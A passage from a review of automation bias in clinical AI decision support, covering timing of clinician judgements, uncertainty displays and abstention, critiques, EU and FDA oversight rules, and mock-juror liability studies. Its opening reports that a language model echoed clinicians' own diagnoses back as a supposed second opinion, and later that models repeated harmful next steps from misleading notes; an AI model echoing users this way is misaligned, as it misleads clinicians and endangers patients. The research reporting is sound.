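Having clinicians answer first can fail in another way when the AI is a language model, because the model may repeat their answers back to them as a second opinion. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of Everett and colleagues' trial, examined 58 cases in which the AI was meant to give an independent opinion. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

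One possible safeguard is for the software to store the clinician's judgement without passing it to the model. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes a similar approach, which is to start with a neutral prompt and record the clinician's and the model's judgements separately before either can influence the other. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test.

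Having clinicians make their own assessment before they see the model's output may also reassure patients. In vignette experiments reported in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people were averse to physicians using diagnostic AI, but not if the physician made an independent assessment first.

When a GP runs a model several times in one consultation, only the judgement recorded before the first run is fully independent, because the GP has seen a score by the second. Requiring a new estimate before each run would still show how the GP's thinking changed, but it would lengthen consultations that cancer risk tools already seem to prolong.

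### Showing uncertainty or withholding an answer

Clinicians say they want to know how sure a model is. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, surveyed 23 health professionals who treated cancer patients with COVID-19. All but one wanted to see the uncertainty behind a recommendation, and slightly fewer wanted to know which factors contributed to it. Yet only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed tested a display of certainty.

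One of the two studies found that the certainty display improved diagnostic performance overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain, possibly because they stopped checking. In the other study, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain but did not help less expert clinicians. A certainty display thus reduces reliance on doubtful advice but may increase reliance on errors the AI presents with high certainty, which are the hardest to catch.

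Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists were less accurate when the AI gave an intermediate probability than when it gave none. This is an argument for abstention, in which the software displays nothing when the model is unsure.

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, an older study of chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, explains why this could work. Physicians were more accurate than the model on X-rays where the model was uncertain, and the model was often more accurate on those where physicians were uncertain. A strategy in which the model read first and deferred to physicians when uncertain was more accurate than either alone. Because that strategy leaves the other X-rays entirely to the model, it does not test whether physicians who read every X-ray would be misled less. The 2025 respiratory failure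 experiment mentioned earlier tested this and found that withholding unreliable predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall.

Abstention hides right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and the software hides its answers in the 200 cases where it is least certain. If the model is right in 130 of those 200, clinicians avoid 70 wrong answers but lose 130 right ones. Abstention helps only if clinicians do better on those 200 cases without the model's answers than with them. They might, if uncertain answers confuse them as they confused the radiologists.

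The other 800 answers now include only 30 errors, so clinicians will have even more reason to trust them. If the software usually displays a warning when it detects something, a radiologist may also take a blank screen to mean that there is nothing to find. The software therefore needs to show when the model has abstained.

Allowing a model to answer only when it has enough evidence may leave clinicians without help much of the time. CORA checks whether it has found enough evidence to answer and searches again if it hasn't. On a set of 4,855 questions, it met its own standard for sufficient evidence within three searches for only 45.5%. A version that gave no answer to the rest would be safer but much less useful.

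### Options, warnings and critiques

Clinicians might think more carefully if decision-support models offered something less prescriptive than a single recommendation. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which instructions produced more agreement with the AI than neutral descriptions did. But less agreement does not necessarily mean better decisions, and a sepsis experiment released in October 2026 distinguishes between the two.

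*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports that 228 US critical care physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six difficult patients. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three formats of AI advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI. Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment beforehand.

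| Advice | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | Result if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats changed decision quality significantly compared with no advice. Showing a single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than listing options to avoid, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. When a recommendation was bad, physicians tended to choose a neighbouring treatment rather than simply ignore the advice, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the drug. Several said the recommendation had made them think again, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

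Listing options to avoid can also mislead physicians. When the AI wrongly listed good treatments as ones to avoid, physicians chose them in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI. Five of the physicians who saw options to consider commented that conflicting options confused or frustrated them. That group as a whole chose a listed option about as often when the advice was poor as when it was good.

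The experiment used hard cases in which this AI performed badly, so it can't show how the formats compare when the advice is usually right. In that situation, a single recommendation might produce more uncritical agreement, and that agreement would usually be correct.

Unlike these formats, a critique responds to what the clinician has already decided. For example, the model might display a note that a diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome does not explain the patient's iron deficiency, leaving the GP to think of an alternative. In principle, this preserves the clinician's reasoning and gives them a specific claim to check. No experiment described here has compared a critique with an answer from the same model. Everett and colleagues' system displayed both criticisms of physicians' diagnoses and its own diagnoses, so its success cannot be attributed to the critiques alone.

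The safety net in the German mammography software and Penda's tool in Nairobi, both in daily use, come close to pure critiques. Both seem to have helped, but clinicians rejected or only partly followed much of the advice, including much that the expert panel in Nairobi considered sound. Critiques also don't prevent omission errors when the model makes the same mistake as the clinician, and a green tick may then make the clinician more confident in that mistake.

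### Safeguards for a model consulted in stages

Most of these experiments gave clinicians one piece of advice per case, based on a complete description. A GP who returns to a calculator as findings arrive also needs protection against blank fields and double counting. Researchers have proposed several safeguards against these problems, but they seem to have tested only one, which concerns language models, and only in simulation.

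**The display could list missing inputs** and explain how the program has treated them, for example "1.4%, assuming a normal blood test". This would correct the most misleading feature of the score in the earlier example, where the GP had not yet ordered the test. Inputs that are present can still be poor, and *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, an October 2026 review, recommends checking their quality. It describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound software, and the software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator.

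A list of blank fields also covers only the fields that the program has. The COVID-19 tool that Wysocki and colleagues studied assessed only the severity of that disease. In one invented case, it recommended discharging a patient whose kidneys were failing after chemotherapy, and a list of blank fields would not have shown the doctor this problem. The drawbacks of showing blanks are probably small, though GPs will learn to skip a long list that appears on every screen, and some will order tests just to clear it.

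**Giving a range.** In the same example, a patient whose blood test result is unknown has a risk of 2%, which becomes 1.4% if the test is normal and 9.3% if it is abnormal. A GP who sees "1.4% to 9.3%" can tell that the test could change the decision, since the referral threshold is 3%. But a GP who takes the middle of the range will think the risk is above 5% and refer every such patient. It would be better for the software to show the 2% risk, the risk after each test result, and how likely each result is. About one in 13 of these patients will have an abnormal test.

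Ranges quickly become too wide to be useful as the number of missing tests grows. With three independent tests of this kind missing, the range runs from 0.7% to 72%, although only about one patient in 840 would have abnormal results on all three. Naming the missing test most likely to change the decision would be more helpful.

**Withholding the score until the GP has entered a minimum set of fields** prevents a low early score from ending the consultation too soon. But it also removes the early prompt, and in the timing trials a list of possible diagnoses seemed most useful to GPs when it appeared early. A compromise would be to show suggested questions from the start and the score only once the minimum set is complete. If that set includes a blood test, the GP can't use the score to decide whether to order one.

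**Logging each run.** The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result, the final decision and any override, so that a department can count correct first decisions that became wrong after the AI's result, as well as errors the AI corrected. For staged use, the log would also need to show which fields were blank at each run. A log does not stop a mistake as it happens, although the pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked its output more. Logging could also encourage defensive decisions if clinicians expect a court to read the log.

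**Telling a language model that the clinician is unsure** can reduce its reliance on misleading notes. Lopez and colleagues found that such notes made GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash less likely to list the correct diagnosis. They tested three remedies: putting a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the notes, instructing the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician, and doing both. All three returned GPT-5 and Gemini to their performance without notes, and Claude did slightly better with a statement of doubt than without any notes.

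The methods also reduced how often the models repeated harmful next steps. The share of moderately harmful steps repeated in more than half of runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%, but the share for potentially fatal steps fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%. One method increased the number of potentially fatal steps that GPT-5 repeated at least once.

This safeguard had almost no measured downside, because the models benefited from an expert's notes as much as before. But someone has to add the statement. A clinician who is confidently wrong will not express doubt, so the software should probably add the statement every time. The safeguard also changes only the model's answer, and no clinician has yet used it in an experiment.

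Lopez and colleagues also ran a model 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. This removed most of the harmful steps that the models had repeated at least once, but also 20.5% of the helpful steps that an expert had suggested. Few other tests of safeguards have measured the loss of helpful advice so directly.

### What the studies have measured

These safeguards are hard to rank because most of them have been tested in very few studies. Of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, 34 examined clinicians' expertise and 19 examined explanations, but other features of the software's design appeared in only one or two studies each. The review covers research up to May 2025, so it leaves out the nudge trial, the sepsis experiment and the tests of step-by-step reasoning and citations. These add useful evidence, but mostly one study per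 safeguard.

Only five of the 45 studies measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. Two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. Without this measurement, researchers can't tell whether a safeguard helps clinicians recognise errors or only makes them agree more or less often. Jackson and colleagues recommend that designers aim for "appropriate trust" rather than more trust, which amounts to judging a safeguard by how clinicians respond to both right and wrong advice.

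The review included only studies with at least 30 participants, which excluded small experiments such as the English eye-tracking study of ten readers. Even among these larger studies, only two took place in real clinical work, and researchers controlled the supposed AI's advice in 12. Only one tracked how clinicians' behaviour changed over time, and it lasted two weeks. The physicians in the nudge trial saw the coloured signals in a single session of about 75 minutes, which is too short to show whether they would still notice a red signal after six months.

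## What regulators and courts expect of the clinician

Although the evidence for these safeguards is limited, regulators and courts expect the clinician to catch a model's mistakes, and some of their rules depend on the clinician doing so.

### The European duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it.

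A manufacturer has to help clinicians stay aware of automation bias but does not have to show that they resist it. Awareness did not protect the students in the electronic prescribing experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on manufacturers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also see problems with enforcing a duty about awareness. An inspector can easily check whether a manual contains a warning, but finding out whether clinicians over-rely on a system takes an experiment with an unaided control group.

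The Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 does not require this for a scan that an AI has rated normal, even if only one radiologist reads it, as in the Swedish screening trial.

These duties do not yet bind manufacturers of medical devices. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). AI systems covered by EU device law now have until 2 August 2028 (Morgan Lewis, *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments*, 2026). Even then, the simplest devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, will fall outside the high-risk category. The Commission will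 also be able to waive duties that device law already imposes (RAPS, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*).

The duties could also change before they apply. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). When members of the European Parliament considered a similar change to the AI Act, the campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it. The amending law left medical devices under the AI Act, but the revision of device law is still open. Parliament planned to vote on it in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación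 de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Independent review in the United States

Under US law, whether decision-support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software has been exempt from medical device law if it meets four criteria, which are explained in the current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, and it must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

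Software that reads mammograms fails the first criterion, so it is always a regulated device. Cancer risk calculators are harder to classify, and the FDA's position on risk scores has changed. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the FDA's 2022 guidance with the revision of 6 January 2026, which the agency replaced with another version on 29 January. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* describes what the FDA wrote about automation bias in 2022.

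| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a specific disease | Regulated | FDA will not enforce device rules in some cases, such as future heart risk |
| Single recommendation | Regulated | FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Automation bias | May be more likely with a single answer than with a list | No comparison with lists |
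| Where automation bias matters | Whether software supports or directs the clinician | Whether the clinician can review the recommendation independently |

The FDA has chosen not to act against certain kinds of risk score, but they are not exempt, and it could change its mind. It still intends to regulate software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, because it believes that automation bias increases when clinicians have no time to consider other information. Its examples do not include a bowel cancer calculator, but one that uses only symptoms and blood results looks much like the software it has chosen not to act against.

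The evidence for the FDA's views on automation bias is thin. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a ranked list misled radiologists more than a single answer did, the opposite of what the FDA's 2022 guidance suggested. Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA cites only one article for its concern, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) objected on legal grounds, arguing that Congress cannot have considered automation bias disqualifying, because it exempted software that makes recommendations.

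The FDA recommends that developers meet the test of independent review by describing in plain language how they built and validated the software, and by making the output show missing or unexpected inputs. Showing missing inputs would help a GP whose calculator assumes a normal result for a blood test nobody has ordered. But the recommendations are not binding, and the test depends on whether the developer intends clinicians to be able to review the basis of a recommendation. Some developers may need to run usability tests, but the FDA does not generally ask for proof that clinicians do review that basis or notice when a recommendation is wrong.

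Clinicians can review the evidence and still be wrong, as some physicians were after checking CORA's sources. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the new guidance but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if developers have not validated them properly. If the FDA does not review such a score and the clinician misses an error in it, there may be no other independent check.

The UK seems to have no comparable rule on over-reliance. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article about the UK and Ireland, reported that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for AI in healthcare.

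### Telling physicians that they are responsible

If responsibility makes clinicians careful, stating it clearly should improve their diagnoses. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) reports a randomised trial of this idea. Liu and Wu analysed results from 96 licensed physicians, 24 in each of four groups, after excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2). If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could revise theirs.

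Three groups read a statement allocating responsibility between the physician and the AI's developers, then saw matching prompts as they worked. The first group's statement gave the physician full responsibility, and the second group's divided it equally. In the third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and ChatGPT disagreed. The control group received no statement.

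| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
| Reminder at disagreements | 71.7% | 4 points |

Full responsibility made no discernible difference, although the confidence interval for accuracy ran from about 9 points worse to 10 points better. Equal responsibility significantly widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, but its effect on accuracy could be due to chance. The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (95% confidence interval about 4 to 21).

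It is less clear why the reminders worked. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with ChatGPT and revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and both groups did so more often than the other two. Their initial accuracy did not differ significantly either, yet the dynamic group's final accuracy was 22 points higher. The reminders may have led to better revisions, but Liu and Wu do not report ChatGPT's accuracy or separate its right advice from its wrong advice. The trial therefore cannot show whether any of the statements reduced automation bias. A reminder triggered by disagreement also won't appear when the physician and the model make the same mistake.

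The trial tested an on-screen statement telling participants they were responsible, not the threat of a lawsuit. The statement may not have made them feel the kind of accountability that was associated with more careful checking among pilots, and Liu and Wu did not measure whether it did.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who used AI

There are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study, so researchers ask people to judge hypothetical ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) presented such cases to 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The later study included physicians because German courts rely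 heavily on medical experts they appoint.

In the newer study's scenario, a doctor consulted an AI before choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, who later came to harm. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either followed the advice or rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

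| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The first two rows describe the same treatment, as do the last two, so the differences within each pair come from the AI's advice. US adults rated a doctor who followed the AI 0.42 points more favourably for either dose. The largest difference was 0.76 points, among German physicians rating a doctor whose nonstandard dose had the AI's support. All six differences favour the doctor who followed the AI, and four are statistically significant.

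In this experiment, participants judged accepting and rejecting unusual AI advice about equally, although some legal scholars had expected the law to discourage doctors from following it. Participants thought worse of a doctor who rejected advice to give standard care. But every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so none of these decisions seemed clearly unreasonable. The experiment used only one case, and participants gave ratings rather than verdicts.

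Jurors seem to treat missed findings similarly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which lay participants read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants were more likely to blame the radiologist if an AI had detected the abnormality, but less so if they knew the AI's error rates. This makes sense because a juror sees only the one correct flag, not the many false ones a radiologist sees in screening.

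The order of reading matters to jurors too. In another experiment, 282 participants considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by adopting a clinician-first workflow. However, the patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the result does not show that this workflow makes care safer.

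### What fear of a lawsuit might do

These experiments suggest that fear of liability gives clinicians a reason to accept flags, though they measured how people judge doctors, not how doctors respond. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a lawyer may find the disagreement easy to prove. The same review cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% reported fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. If that fear leads them to recall more healthy women, those women will face anxiety and extra tests.

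When the AI flags nothing, fear of liability could make a clinician either less or more likely to keep searching. Penn State reports that mock jurors in the earlier experiment were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with an AI than for disagreeing with it. A radiologist who agrees with the AI therefore has some legal protection if both miss a cancer, and less reason to keep searching. But a clinician who fears missing any cancer may disregard the AI's reassurance, as some GPs did when they ignored low cancer scores. Hospitals might also avoid buying the software so that lawyers have no AI findings to use against them.

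### Vigilance or blame

Supporters of a strict duty of vigilance argue that holding clinicians fully liable keeps patients safe. The clinician can notice information the model doesn't take as input, has the authority to override it, and is often the last person who can prevent harm. If following the software were always a defence, clinicians would have less reason to check it.

Critics reply that the duty assumes clinicians can catch errors, when often they can't. One complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea". If a manufacturer's display makes readers search less, or a hospital gives them 20 seconds per scan, punishing the reader doesn't fix the cause. Radiologists disagree about who should answer for the AI's errors. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to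 take legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Much depends on whether a court compares the clinician with practitioners who use the software or with those who don't. Participants in the chemotherapy experiment had to consider what careful practitioners would do in the same or similar circumstances, which might or might not include having the software. When the English screening readers worked alone, they typically found most of the cancers that their software missed, but they found fewer than half when they used it. A radiologist who missed such a cancer while using the software would have done worse than most careful readers working alone, but no worse than most careful readers using the same software.

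A court that compares a radiologist with unaided readers would apply a standard that the software makes harder to meet. If the court instead compares the radiologist with other users of the software, the patient may have no claim against the radiologist and would have to claim against the hospital or the manufacturer. Holm and colleagues favour no-fault compensation, which would pay the patient without requiring proof that anyone was negligent.
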